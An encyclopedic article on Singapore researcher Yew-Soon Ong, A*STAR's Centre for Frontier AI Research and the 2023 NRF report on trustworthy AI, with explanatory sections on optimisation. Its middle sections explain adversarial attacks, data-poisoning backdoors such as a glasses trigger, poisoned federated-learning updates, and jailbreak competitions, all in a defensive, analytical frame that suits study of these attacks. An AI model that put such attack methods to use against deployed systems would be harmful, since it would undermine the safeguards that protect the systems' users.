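# Yew-Soon Ong and Singapore's research agenda for trustworthy AI

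## Ong's career, his research centre and the sources for his views

Yew-Soon Ong (also written Ong Yew Soon) is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He works on evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the better ones. From 2019 to 2026 he was also Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR). While in that post he led the team behind *New Foundations of AI*, a 2023 study of the AI research that Singapore should invest in for the long term. It is the fullest statement on trustworthy and safe AI published under his name, but seven other researchers are also named on it, so it is hard to tell which views are Ong's own.

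Three public bodies recur in Ong's career. A*STAR is Singapore's lead public-sector research and development agency. It runs institutes in fields from immunology to microelectronics and tries to connect universities with industry. The National Research Foundation (NRF) plans and funds public research in multi-year tranches called Research, Innovation and Enterprise. AI Singapore is a national programme, begun in May 2017, that brings local research institutions together with AI start-ups and companies. The NRF drives it jointly with a ministry and a government agency for the digital sector, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026).

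Besides his post at A*STAR, Ong was a scientific adviser to the NRF for its Singapore Digital Economy Initiative and a member of AI Singapore's management and scientific committee, according to an older A*STAR profile, *Professor Ong Yew Soon*. His views on what Singapore should fund are therefore those of an insider.

### From engineering design to Chief AI Scientist

Ong trained as an electrical engineer at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), then completed his doctorate at the University of Southampton in Britain in 2002. NTU's page on him gives the thesis title as *Artificial Intelligence in Complex Engineering Design*. He did the work under a partnership between Southampton, British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce. He has since received research funding from Boeing, Rolls-Royce and Honda's European research institute, and from 2013 he led a data analytics programme in a laboratory that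 Rolls-Royce and NTU ran together.

Ong joined the faculty of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in 2002 and became a full professor in 2015. He then chaired the School of Computer Science and Engineering, though sources differ on the dates. His NTU page lists 2016 to 2019, a curriculum vitae hosted by NTU lists January 2016 to August 2018, and A*STAR's older profile lists February 2016 to August 2018. The two sources that include months are probably more reliable. If so, he had already left the chair when he became President's Chair Professor in Computer Science at NTU on 1 April 2019 and Chief AI Scientist of A*STAR on 1 May 2019.

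He held both until 2026. He is now Endowed Yidan Professor in Artificial Intelligence at NTU and Distinguished AI Fellow at A*STAR, according to his current A*STAR profile, *Prof Ong Yew Soon*. Many web pages still give the old titles, and his NTU page has an out-of-date biography directly below the new one. The change seems to be recent, since A*STAR still called him Chief AI Scientist in mid-May 2026 in *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* (2026), a notice about a large machine learning conference.

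It is unclear whether anyone succeeded Ong as Chief AI Scientist. An earlier A*STAR organisation chart lists him near the top, next to a Chief Quantum Scientist and a chief scientist for biomedical research. A newer chart, which A*STAR drew up around July 2026 or later, includes none of these three posts. It is also much shorter, so A*STAR may have simplified the chart without abolishing the Chief AI Scientist post.

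### The Centre for Frontier AI Research

The most concrete result of Ong's years at A*STAR, apart from the 2023 study, is the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR, pronounced "see-far"), which officially opened on 7 December 2022. Ong took part in the ceremony as Chief AI Scientist, alongside A*STAR's chief executive, Frederick Chew, and the centre's director, Ivor Tsang.

Ong did not run CFAR. In *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025*, a notice congratulating him on an award, A*STAR calls him "instrumental in establishing" the centre and gives his role there as adviser. A congratulatory notice is unlikely to divide credit carefully, but the claim is plausible, since Ong was the agency's chief scientist for AI when it founded the centre and was probably involved. The notice does not show who chose CFAR's research themes, so they are good evidence of A*STAR's priorities but weaker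 evidence of Ong's.

A*STAR describes the centre's work as "use-inspired basic research", that is, research into fundamentals that starts from a practical need. At the opening, A*STAR named three themes:

- Artificial General Intelligence, which meant AI that reasons in a more human-like way. The plan was to join up separate abilities, such as recognising objects and reasoning about them, so that a model could cope with situations it had not met before.
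- Resilient and Safe AI, which meant models that stay reliable when the data they meet in use differ from the data they learned from, with self-driving vehicles and automated diagnosis as the examples.
- Sustainable AI, which meant cutting the computing power and carbon emissions that AI models need, and also using AI on environmental and climate problems.

The centre later added a fourth theme on theory and optimisation, which appears in A*STAR's *Fundamental AI*, and then a fifth, AI for Science. In 2026 A*STAR replaced the five with a new set of four. A*STAR has not explained how the old names map onto the new, so this table pairs them by subject matter alone.

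| December 2022 | Before the 2026 change | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence | Artificial General Intelligence | Agentic Super Intelligence |
| Resilient and Safe AI | Resilient and Safe AI | Ethical and Trustworthy AI |
| Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | no counterpart |
| | Theory and Optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |
| | AI for Science | AI for Transdisciplinary Science |

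The new name in the first row is much more ambitious, since "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. A*STAR uses it more modestly, for autonomous agents that learn, reason, collaborate and keep improving in order "to amplify human expertise". In the second row, "safe" is no longer in the title but is still in the description, where the aim is now safe and transparent AI that "acts responsibly" and earns trust. This aim is broader and vaguer than the one from 2022. A researcher can measure whether a model recovers from a shift in its data, but it is much harder to say what would count as earning trust through real-world impact, as A*STAR now describes the goal.

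Sustainable AI is the theme closest to Ong's own public writing and the only one with no successor. Although the heading is gone, the centre's researchers still work on the subject. Several of the 27 papers that CFAR researchers had accepted at the 2026 conference are about making AI more efficient. Some shrink the datasets that models train on, and others speed up language models by having a faster model draft text for a slower one to check.

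Ong co-authored four of the centre's papers on the same list. They cover planning by several AI agents together, whether language models can come up with more than one valid hypothesis, solving many optimisation problems at once, and getting a neural network to estimate how uncertain it is. The last is the closest to safety. At least five other papers deal directly with attacks on AI systems or defences against them, including one on objects that a self-driving car's laser sensor cannot detect, and he co-authored none of them. This is weak evidence, because the list covers one conference in one year and he publishes a great deal elsewhere, but it is a reason to be careful about treating CFAR's safety research as his personal research programme.

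On 1 July 2026 A*STAR also merged its infocomm and high-performance computing institutes into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing. CFAR is now one of the new institute's centres, still led by Tsang. A*STAR lists a separate "Safety & Security" group, led by Marcus Tan.

### The 2023 study

While A*STAR was preparing to open CFAR, Ong was leading a larger project for the NRF, a study of AI. It was one of a series that the NRF had begun under its funding plan for the period to 2025, each on a field of science that it thought deserved attention and investment. The work ran from August 2021 to January 2023 and resulted in *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (National Research Foundation, Singapore, 2023).

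The team's brief was to compare Singapore's AI research with the rest of the world's, identify long-term foundations worth investing in, review the technologies that would build towards those foundations, and suggest research topics and applications.

Ong led seven other researchers. Two came from NTU, two from the National University of Singapore, and one each from Singapore Management University, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and CFAR. An A*STAR official joined them as public officer, and two NRF staff served as the secretariat. The team held workshops with AI specialists, experts from other disciplines, heads of government agencies, industry leaders and members of the public. Contributors came from law, psychology, sociology and neuroscience as well as computer science. The organisers sought outside review from the NRF's Scientific Advisory Board, a committee of government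 scientific advisers, and AI researchers abroad.

So many people were consulted on the document over seventeen months that it probably reflects what the group could agree on. The group also had an interest in the outcome, since every researcher in it worked at a Singapore university or at A*STAR, which would carry out whatever research the NRF decided to fund. The outside reviewers only partly protect against this conflict of interest.

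The team proposed four "foundation capabilities", which it says it conceived "with the strategy of balancing AI risks and growth":

- Responsible AI covers human responsibility for how people deploy AI, and the building of systems in line with human principles and values.
- Sustainable AI is AI that can keep advancing without an ever-growing appetite for data, computing power and other limited resources.
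- Rationalizable AI (the team's own coinage, or at least not a standard term) is AI whose behaviour people can explain as they would explain a person's, by its reasoning and by causes and effects.
- Synergistic AI is about specialised AI components working together in one machine, and about humans and machines making up for each other's weaknesses.

Two of the four overlap with CFAR's founding themes, and Sustainable AI has the same name in both lists. The centre opened about a month before the team finished, Ong was involved in both, and another member of the team, Cheston Tan, was a senior scientist at CFAR. So the two lists are better read as the result of discussions among a fairly small group of people than as independent support for the same priorities.

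The document lists ten research topics under the four foundations. The first is "trustworthy, safe, resilient, ethical and humane" AI. Others include explainable AI, causal inference, and the pooling of data and models across organisations. Two of the topics match the research interests on Ong's NTU page almost word for word: transfer and multi-task decision-making, and "learning and artificial evolution". These may be the parts of the document he influenced most, rather than the pages on safety, but this is a guess.

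According to the notice at the front, the document's contents and opinions belong to the study team and "may not represent the opinions of NRF". The NRF holds the copyright and asks to be cited as the author, so in a bibliography the document can be mistaken for a statement of government policy.

In *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), an article in Ethos, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, Bernice Khoo of the digital ministry and Marvin Lee of the NRF nonetheless call the study "a key reference" for the country's research priorities in AI. They name three priorities, Responsible AI, Resource-efficient AI and Reasoning AI, where the team had four. Responsible AI keeps its name and now includes the problem of opaque "black box" models, much of which the team had put under Rationalizable AI. Resource-efficient AI is a plainer name for the team's Sustainable AI, and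 Reasoning AI now includes the idea of humans and AI working together. The officials thus kept most of the team's substance but dropped half of its vocabulary. Roughly speaking, the study influences the people who write national research plans but is not binding.

Beh Kian Teik also links the two bodies. He became chief executive of the NRF in August 2022, when the study had about five months to run, and he now heads A*STAR, where Ong is a fellow. A*STAR's profile of him, *Mr Beh Kian Teik*, credits him with using this series of studies to keep Singapore's basic research at the cutting edge.

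### What is in Ong's own voice

Ong has said little to the public about AI policy in his own name. The clearest case is a 2022 commentary he wrote with Lim Keng Hui, which A*STAR presents in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Sustainable Initiatives*. It discusses making AI use less energy and applying it to environmental problems. Lim was then executive director of A*STAR's Institute of High Performance Computing, and by the end of the year he attended the CFAR opening with Ong as an assistant chief executive of the agency.

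Interviews or talks in which Ong alone sets out a position on AI safety are hard to find in English, though Singapore's Chinese-language press may well have some. The official profiles are no substitute. A*STAR writes that his current research aims at "trustworthy, resilient and scientifically grounded AI". The agency, and presumably Ong, approve of that description, but it does not show what he thinks makes an AI system trustworthy or how worried he is about systems that are not.

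A remark on AI by "Professor Ong" or "Dr Ong" in a Singapore newspaper may not be Yew-Soon Ong's. Luke Ong, also a computer scientist at NTU, has worked with AI Singapore, and Ong Chen Hui works at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the digital-sector agency that helps drive that programme.

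## What the 2023 report means by trustworthy and safe AI

"Responsible AI" is the broadest of the four foundations in the National Research Foundation's 2023 report. Its stated aim, "human flourishing and wellbeing", rules out very little, so Ong's team distils the idea into five qualities:

- Trustworthy AI is available, reliable and secure, and its governance is transparent and accountable.
- Safe AI preserves privacy, data security and the confidentiality of its users.
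- Resilient AI keeps making accurate predictions even when someone attacks it.
- Ethical AI avoids bias by race, gender or any other factor, even when its data or algorithms introduce such bias.
- Humane AI fits human values, adds to human abilities, empowers individuals and society, and respects people's autonomy.

The team concedes that the five overlap and have no clear boundaries.

### The narrow meaning of "safe"

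This definition limits "safe" to data protection, so a hospital model that recommends the wrong drug is still "safe" as long as it keeps patients' records private. The team would presumably call such a model unreliable, and so not trustworthy, but the vocabulary is unusual. AI safety researchers now generally use "safety" for preventing serious harm from AI, including harm from accidents, misuse, and systems that pursue goals their developers never intended or that people can no longer control. The team puts resistance to attack under "resilient" and alignment with human values under "humane".

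The team does not use its own labels consistently, either. Its definitions put attacks under resilience, but in its technical pages it calls adversarial attacks and data poisoning two of the most pressing threats to the "safety" of deep learning.

The team mentions loss of control once, briefly, naming "AI redesigning itself uncontrollably" alongside misuse by malicious people as an example of a risk to manage. None of its ten research topics deals with loss of control. Under "learning and artificial evolution", however, the team writes approvingly of programs that discover complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Researchers choose the goal and run the search, so this is far from a system that rewrites itself against its makers' wishes. But it is still AI designing AI, and this topic would have been a natural place to ask what limits such a search needs.

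Under "humane," the team recommends AI that augments people instead of replacing them, and more women and ethnic minorities in AI research. Here too, a developer could not use either recommendation to check whether a particular model's goals match human values.

### Adversarial attacks

The technical programme is mostly about attacks on AI models. In an adversarial attack, someone makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the team's example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign.

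For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels the input "stop sign" whenever the score is positive. An attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 takes 0.2 off the score, and raising x₂ by 0.1 takes off another 0.1, so the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.3. The input (0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.2, and the attack turns it into (0.4, 0.9), with a score of −0.1, so the label changes. The input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.5, which the attack can only lower to 0.2, so the label stays the same.

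Images have many more inputs, which helps the attacker. If a classifier gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of only 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 1, so changes too faint for a person to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

The defences that the team considers most effective use adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked examples. The team describes the idea in words. Its standard mathematical form comes from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which the team cites:

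min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for the right answer and δ for the attacker's change. The limit on each change is ε (0.1 in the example), and L measures how wrong the model is. The inner "max" is the attacker's search for the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer "min" is the trainer's search for parameters that do well on average even against that change. In practice, a program alternately attacks a batch of examples and adjusts the model on the results. For the two-input classifier, this would favour weights that classify the training examples correctly despite any permitted change.

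No simple formula gives the worst change for a neural network. The program has to search for it in small steps, which slows training, and a better search may later find an attack that training missed. The team also describes methods that make predictions less sensitive to small changes, and "provable defences", which guarantee some level of performance under attack. The figure of 0.3 above gives a simple proof of this kind, since no permitted change can overturn a score of 0.5. Such a proof is much harder to produce for a large network, and it covers only the changes that the defender thought to permit.

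Ong's own research probably influenced these pages. The team cites a 2021 work by Alvin Chan of NTU for its claim about the two most pressing threats. It also cites three papers that Chan and Ong wrote with others, two on making image models robust and one on poisoning text datasets.

The team expected a long "arms race" between attackers and defenders, and has been largely right so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes adversarial training as "a standard but flawed defense". It cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. It also finds that developers have made these safeguards much harder to get around, so attacks seem to take more effort but remain possible.

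But attacks have changed. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards can write anything, including a long story in which the forbidden request seems reasonable, instead of having to stay within 0.1 of an innocent input. The inner "max" then has no obvious limit, so it is much less clear what the model should train against.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. An attacker who can contribute training data corrupts a small part of it to make the model worse. In the more sophisticated version, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular signal appears in its input. A face recognition system at a door might work correctly except that it admits any stranger who wears a certain pair of glasses.

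The team describes several kinds of defence. One filters out training examples that produce unusual statistics inside the network. Another removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, because a backdoor may depend on them. A third uses differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single record can affect the model much. The team says these defences work "under certain conditions". The filter, for instance, needs poisoned examples to look different from clean ones, and a careful attacker will try to make them look the same.

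The concern applies at least as much to language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, where almost anyone can publish.

### Federated learning

For privacy, the team's main proposal is federated learning, which lets several organisations or devices train one model without handing over their data. It has four steps:

1. A central server chooses which participants will take part, at random or with an algorithm.
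2. The server sends them the parameters of the current shared model.
3. Each participant trains the model further on its own data.
4. The participants send back their new parameters, and the server combines them into a new shared model.

The last step is commonly an average that weights each participant by its number of records. Suppose one hospital has 100 records and arrives at 0.2 for some parameter, while another has 300 records and arrives at 0.6. The new value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5. The server does this for every parameter and starts another round, and no patient's record leaves its hospital.

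The team acknowledges several weaknesses in federated learning. Participants have different equipment and kinds of data. Some would rather keep their own models, and none can be sure that the others are contributing safe data. Communication overhead is also a problem, although the team elsewhere credits federated learning with "eliminating data communication overhead". Both can be true, since the raw data stay in place while the parameters are sent back and forth.

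The security problems are more serious. An attacker may be able to work out from the model whether a certain person's record was in the training data. A participant can also poison its data or poison the parameters directly. If the smaller hospital in the example sends −1.4 instead of 0.2, the shared value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The server cannot inspect the hospital's records to find out why. It could reject values that look strange, but an honest hospital with unusual patients may send them too.

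The team suggests federated learning as a way to make AI more trustworthy immediately after urging developers to check every stage for points where an attacker could get in. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because federated learning removes one such point, the central store of data, but turns every participant into a new one. In the team's own terms, a system can become "safer" and less "resilient" at the same time. The team's case for federated learning as a security measure therefore seems weak, though it may still suit hospitals, which often cannot share records at all.

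Ong has kept working on the subject. His dblp bibliography lists a 2025 conference paper, *FedRLHF*, which applies federated learning to training on human feedback. Developers commonly use people's ratings of answers to shape how a language model behaves, and those ratings can be private too.

### Explanation, causes and uncertainty

Rationalizable AI, the foundation concerned with AI whose behaviour people can explain, addresses models that learn the wrong thing even when nobody attacks them. The team's best example is a system that learned from hospital records that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Because asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually put these patients in intensive care, where they did better than average, and the system learned only from those good results.

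Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of the asthma patients die in intensive care and 10% of other patients die on an ordinary ward, but 20% of the asthma patients would die if they were treated on the ward. The system's estimate of 5% is accurate for asthma patients as the hospital treats them now. If the hospital used that estimate to decide who could do without intensive care, it would send the asthma patients to the ward, where four times as many of them would die.

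The team wants AI that can explain its reasoning, understand cause and effect, and recognize its own uncertainty.

An explanation would let a doctor notice the absurd rule. The team tells the story as a warning about AI that people cannot understand, but it also says the system was rule-based, so people could read what it had learned. The story is therefore better evidence for the value of readable models. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

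It also complicates the "fundamental trade-off" that the team sees between accuracy and explainability. A model with the false rule would probably score better than one without it when tested on more records from the same hospital, so some of the accuracy that developers give up for a sensible model may not be worth having.

For opaque models, the team discusses explanations that a separate method produces afterwards. It says that researchers have no agreed way to measure how good these explanations are, and that most of them serve engineers rather than ordinary users. The team's standard is that people should be able to explain an AI's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behaviour". This raises a further difficulty, because today's language models readily give plausible, human-sounding reasons that may have little to do with what actually produced their answers.

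Causal reasoning deals with the asthma problem more directly, because it concerns what would happen if the hospital changed the treatment. The team also gives the example of countries that eat a lot of chocolate and win a lot of Nobel Prizes, where national income is the cause of both. The team is too optimistic in claiming that AI can reuse a causal relation in any domain without new data, as with the law of gravity. Few relations in medicine are that universal, because the effect of a treatment can depend on the patient and the hospital. It is also often impossible to tell from records alone what caused what.

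Awareness of uncertainty would help when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. It probably would not have prevented the asthma error, because the records were consistent and a well-calibrated model could have given high confidence to the wrong conclusion.

Ong has a recent paper on this last subject. According to A*STAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* (2026), he and three co-authors developed DAPPr, a method for estimating how much a neural network does not know. It uses possibility theory, an alternative to probability. Probabilities of competing answers must add up to 1, so a model with no evidence about two answers might give each 0.5, as it would for a fair coin. In possibility theory, both can have the value 1, meaning that nothing rules out either. Working out what all the plausible versions of a large network would predict takes a lot of computation, so DAPPr trains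 a simpler function to approximate the result. A*STAR reports that DAPPr performs comparably to or better than existing "evidential" methods, which also have a network estimate its own uncertainty.

### How much control to give an AI

Synergistic AI is the foundation that covers how AI components work with each other and with people. The team argues that humans and AI are unlikely to replace each other fully because they have different strengths. AI does not tire and already beats people at some tasks, while people handle unfamiliar situations better. The team also calls AI "compartmentalized", with separate systems for vision and language. That description is now out of date because leading models handle text, images and sound together, and this weakens the general argument.

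The team discusses how much control to give an algorithm and writes that a "60-40% human-AI partnership seems the most plausible", because humans would still have more control. The team does not say what the percentages are shares of. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 30% and a model puts it at 80%. If 60-40 means weighting their opinions, the joint estimate is 50%. If it means dividing up the cases, the model decides 40 out of every 100 patients on its own, which is much riskier.

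The team's only cited source for the figure is David De Cremer and Jack McGuire's *Human–Algorithm Collaboration Works Best if Humans Lead (Because it is Fair!)* (2021), published in a journal of social justice research. As the title suggests, its argument for human leadership is about fairness. That may be a good reason to expect workers to accept this arrangement, but it does not show that a 60-40 split prevents more mistakes than 80-20 would, so the figure should not be used as a safety guideline.

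A nominal majority for the human also means little if the human accepts whatever the AI suggests. Ong's co-authored research on this problem in education, as listed by dblp, includes a 2025 paper that developed a scale for measuring how much undergraduates rely on generative AI when they solve problems, and a 2026 paper on whether training in critical thinking changes that reliance.

### Safety research at CFAR and in Ong's recent papers

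CFAR, the A*STAR centre that Ong advised, used the same words differently. In *Resilient & Safe AI*, A*STAR's description of one of the centre's original themes, "safe" means roughly what "resilient" means in the 2023 report.

| | "Safe" | "Resilient" |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 report | protects privacy and data | stays accurate under attack |
| CFAR | withstands attacks and other changes in its data | recovers when it fails to withstand them |

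CFAR's version is probably more useful to an engineer because it separates avoiding a failure from recovering from one. The theme had four research areas: attacks and defences, changes in data between training and use, continual learning (updating a model as conditions change), and explainable AI. Its successor, which A*STAR describes in *Ethical and Trustworthy AI*, adds fairness and privacy, brings in law and the social sciences, and calls for evidence that AI systems work properly before people adopt them widely.

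Most of Ong's recent papers are not about safety. *Ong, Yew Soon*, his page in the machine learning paper index ML Anthology, lists 25 papers from 2025 and 2026, on subjects from vehicle routing to image generation. Five are on robustness to attack, the first of the four areas, all with Junhao Dong as first author. Four of those five titles refer to vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Robust SuperAlignment*, one of the five, takes its name from a term for keeping AI aligned when it is more capable than its supervisors. Judging by its subtitle, it is about passing robustness from weaker models to stronger ones, so its name is not evidence that Ong has moved into research on AI goals.

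*Safe Delta*, which Ong and seven co-authors presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, is closer to what safety researchers now worry about. Many companies let customers fine-tune a language model by training it further on their own data. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. The paper is about preserving safety across many kinds of fine-tuning data.

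### Language models and agents

Several of the 2023 team's concerns still apply to current AI with little change, including bias, poisoned data and the difficulty of explaining large models. The team also foresaw that text generators would make disinformation cheaper to produce and that students would use them for homework.

The 2023 report did not anticipate how much the form of the problem would change. It defines resilience in terms of "predictive accuracy", which suits a model that receives one input and gives one answer. Two 2026 papers by other CFAR researchers, both in A*STAR's conference list, study failures that this definition hardly covers. One tests language models that search the web, a process that creates new risks. The other examines how a model's safety behaviour changes during a conversation. The team finished in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it can hardly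 be blamed for missing these failures. The lack of any research topic on loss of control is harder to excuse, since the team had named that risk itself.

The framework is even harder to apply to agents, which act on a user's behalf by running code or sending messages. An agent can understand its instructions and still delete the wrong files. Its developers have to decide what it may do without approval, how a person can stop it and which of its actions can be undone. The team sensibly advises that humans keep most of the control, but a 60-40 split does not settle any of these decisions.

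## Reusing knowledge to make AI need less data and computing power

Ong is best known for his research on optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions. Much of it is based on the idea that a program should use what it has learned from one problem on similar problems. Most optimisation programs start from scratch every time, which wastes computing power. Ong's team made this reuse a large part of its case for Sustainable AI, though the savings depend heavily on how similar the problems are.

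### Evolutionary and memetic algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms are useful when a program can test a solution but has no formula for improving it. Suppose engineers want the lightest car body that passes a simulated crash. The program might start with 100 random designs and simulate a crash for each. It then combines features from pairs of designs (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), tests the new designs and keeps the best 100 of the old and new ones. After many rounds, the remaining designs are usually much better than the original 100.

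According to the National Research Foundation's 2023 report, evolutionary algorithms typically need thousands of tests, so they are a poor choice when engineers can run only a hundred.

To get more out of each design, memetic computation adds a local search, in which the program adjusts one design in small steps and keeps any change that helps. The population finds promising kinds of design, and the local search refines them. The name comes from "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for a piece of culture that people copy from each other. According to Nanyang Technological University, a citation index featured Ong's work on the subject in August 2007 as one of the most cited emerging areas of research.

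If a local search reduces a design from 400 kg to 380 kg, the program can put the 380 kg design into the population, so that later designs inherit the improvement. Or it can keep the 400 kg design but rank it as if it weighed 380 kg, which favours designs that are easy to improve. This second option resembles the Baldwin effect in biology, in which animals that learn well leave more offspring, even though they do not pass on what they learned. Ong's team considers it a promising way to build neural networks, using evolution to find a starting point and ordinary training to improve on it.

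Local search has its own cost. Ten adjustments to each of 100 designs add 1,000 tests to every round.

### Several problems, one population

In *Multifactorial Evolution* (2016), Gupta, Ong and Feng proposed evolutionary multitasking, in which one population solves several problems, or "tasks", at once. They found that it often speeds up the search. Da, Ong and colleagues set out the algorithm in detail and tested it in *Evolutionary Multitasking for Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2017).

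The method needs a shared encoding, so that a solution to one task can also be read as a solution to the other. Each solution is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the program scales to the ranges used in each task. If the first number stands for a thickness of 2 to 10 mm in one task and 1 to 3 mm in the other, 0.25 means 4 mm in the first and 1.5 mm in the second. If one task has fewer variables, the program ignores the extra numbers for that task.

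The program then ranks the solutions on each task. A solution's "skill factor" is the task on which it ranks best, and its "scalar fitness" is 1 divided by that best rank. With four solutions, the result might look like this:

| Solution | Rank on task one | Rank on task two | Skill factor | Scalar fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | task one | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | task two | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | either (a tie) | 1/2 |
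| D | 3 | 3 | either (a tie) | 1/3 |

If the program keeps only two solutions, it keeps A and B, although each is the worst on the other task. Averaging the ranks would have put C first, but the program is designed to find the best solution to each task, and a compromise between the two would not be useful.

Testing every solution on every task would use up the computing power saved. According to *Multi-Task Optimization and Multi-Task Evolutionary Computation in the Past Five Years*, the standard algorithm does this only for the initial population. After that, each new solution inherits the skill factor of a randomly chosen parent, and the program tests it only on the corresponding task. Da and colleagues avoid testing even the initial solutions on every task by assigning each one to a single task.

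The tasks exchange knowledge when parents with different skill factors produce a new solution together. The random mating probability controls how often this happens. Da and colleagues set it to 0.3, so the program combines about three in ten such pairs. For the other pairs, it makes offspring by slightly changing a copy of each parent. Parents with the same skill factor can always combine.

### When sharing helps and when it does harm

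Suppose each solution is a single number and the best one for task one is 0.50. If the best for task two is 0.52, a good solution to task two is almost right for task one, and borrowing it saves a lot of searching. If the best for task two is 0.90, borrowing takes the search to the wrong place. The program will usually discard the bad offspring, but only after testing each one.

Gupta and Ong (2016), in *Genetic Transfer or Population Diversification?*, describe the ideal case, in which all possible solutions rank in the same order for both tasks. Every step that improves a solution for one task then improves it for the other without extra work.

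Da and colleagues measured how close nine pairs of mathematical test functions come to this ideal, using the correlation between the two rankings. They then compared multitasking with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that solved each task separately. Both had a total of 100,000 tests per pair, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Multitasking was better overall on seven of the nine pairs. These four show how much the results varied (lower scores are better, and the optima are positions in the shared encoding):

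| Pair of tasks | Optima | Correlation | Task one: multitasking / separate | Task two: multitasking / separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock and Rastrigin | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.94 | 1,008 / 24,251 | 288 / 448 |
| Ackley and Schwefel | both 0.92 | 0.00 | 20.2 / 21.2 | 3,700 / 4,119 |
| Rastrigin and Schwefel | 0.50 and 0.92 | 0.00 | 651 / 438 | 3,616 / 4,140 |
| Ackley and Weierstrass | both 0.50 | 0.07 | 20.0 / 5.0 | 19.4 / 13.2 |

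The first three rows roughly fit the simple picture. Sharing helped enormously when the optima were close and the rankings agreed, and helped a little when only the optima were close. When neither was true, sharing made one task worse, though the other still improved.

The last row shows that close optima are not enough. The Weierstrass task used only 25 of the 50 numbers in the encoding, so the other 25 in its solutions were untested, and the Ackley task probably inherited many of them.

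Gupta and Ong found something similar with Sudoku puzzles. A puzzle was easiest to solve alongside another that looked different but had nearly the same answer. Pairing it with an unrelated puzzle helped at first, probably because the extra variety kept the search from settling on an answer too early. After roughly 18,000 tests, the unrelated puzzle slowed the search, so a short trial can make a harmful pairing look useful.

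### Learning how much to share

Users seldom know in advance how alike two tasks are. Later versions of the algorithm, such as MFEA-II, estimate it during the search. Gupta, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Half a Dozen Real-World Applications of Evolutionary Multitasking, and More*, a review that Ong co-authored, explain the approach with a weighted mixture. For two tasks, the search for task one draws new solutions from

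w₁₁ p₁(x) + w₁₂ p₂(x), where w₁₁ + w₁₂ = 1 and neither weight is negative

Here p₁ describes where the current solutions to task one lie, and p₂ does the same for task two. If w₁₂ is 0.2, about one new solution in five comes from task two. The program raises w₁₂ when these solutions do well on task one and lowers it towards 0 when they do badly. This limits the harm but does not remove it, because the program has to test some bad solutions to find out that they are bad. With 100 tasks, it would also have to learn 9,900 of these weights between different tasks.

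The review reports a test in which a neural network had to balance two poles on a moving cart. One pole was always 1 m long, and the task gets harder as the shorter pole approaches that length. The researchers tried shorter poles of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 m. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm succeeded in 27%, 0% and 0% of its runs, respectively. MFEA-II, which used the same crossover and mutation methods but solved all three tasks together, succeeded in 47%, 37% and 17%. Its success rate on the hardest task rose to 27% when it solved that task with only the middle one, so adding more tasks does not always help.

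This is good evidence that sharing can make a search succeed when it would otherwise fail. It is weaker evidence that multitasking is the best way to balance poles, because the comparison was with a basic algorithm and even the best success rate was below half. The people who wrote the review helped invent the method and chose examples to promote its use.

One of their industrial examples relates more directly to saving energy. Two ways of moulding the same composite disk shared three design settings, including mould temperature. When the program optimised both together, it needed about 1,000 simulations to reach a result for one of them that had taken a standard algorithm 2,000.

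Car shapes are harder to share, because a pick-up truck and a hatchback have no obvious matching parameters. In another study that Gupta and colleagues review, researchers trained a neural network to compress three-dimensional car shapes into a common code and to turn codes back into shapes. They then used multitasking to search among the codes. In the best case, this produced a shape with 38.95% less drag than searching on one car at a time with the same computing budget.

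Wang, Feng and colleagues go further in combining multitasking with generative AI. Their method, MFEA-SSG, trains a model to propose good solutions directly. The training uses many artificial tasks, each made by shuffling the order of a problem's variables, so that what the model learns does not depend on any one task. They designed the method for problems where each test takes a lot of resources. This makes sense because training the model also takes computation, which would be wasteful if each test took few resources.

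### The 2022 commentary

Ong and Lim Keng Hui made the case for saving energy in *Making artificial intelligence work for sustainability* (2022), an article in The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper. They argued that AI researchers urgently need to deal with the environmental impact of their work. A*STAR gave this argument as one reason for founding CFAR.

Their first example is AlphaGo Zero, Google's Go-playing program. They say that training it released 96 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 40 days. That is about what ten average Singaporeans are responsible for in a year. It is a small amount for a major research result, and the total for all AI matters much more.

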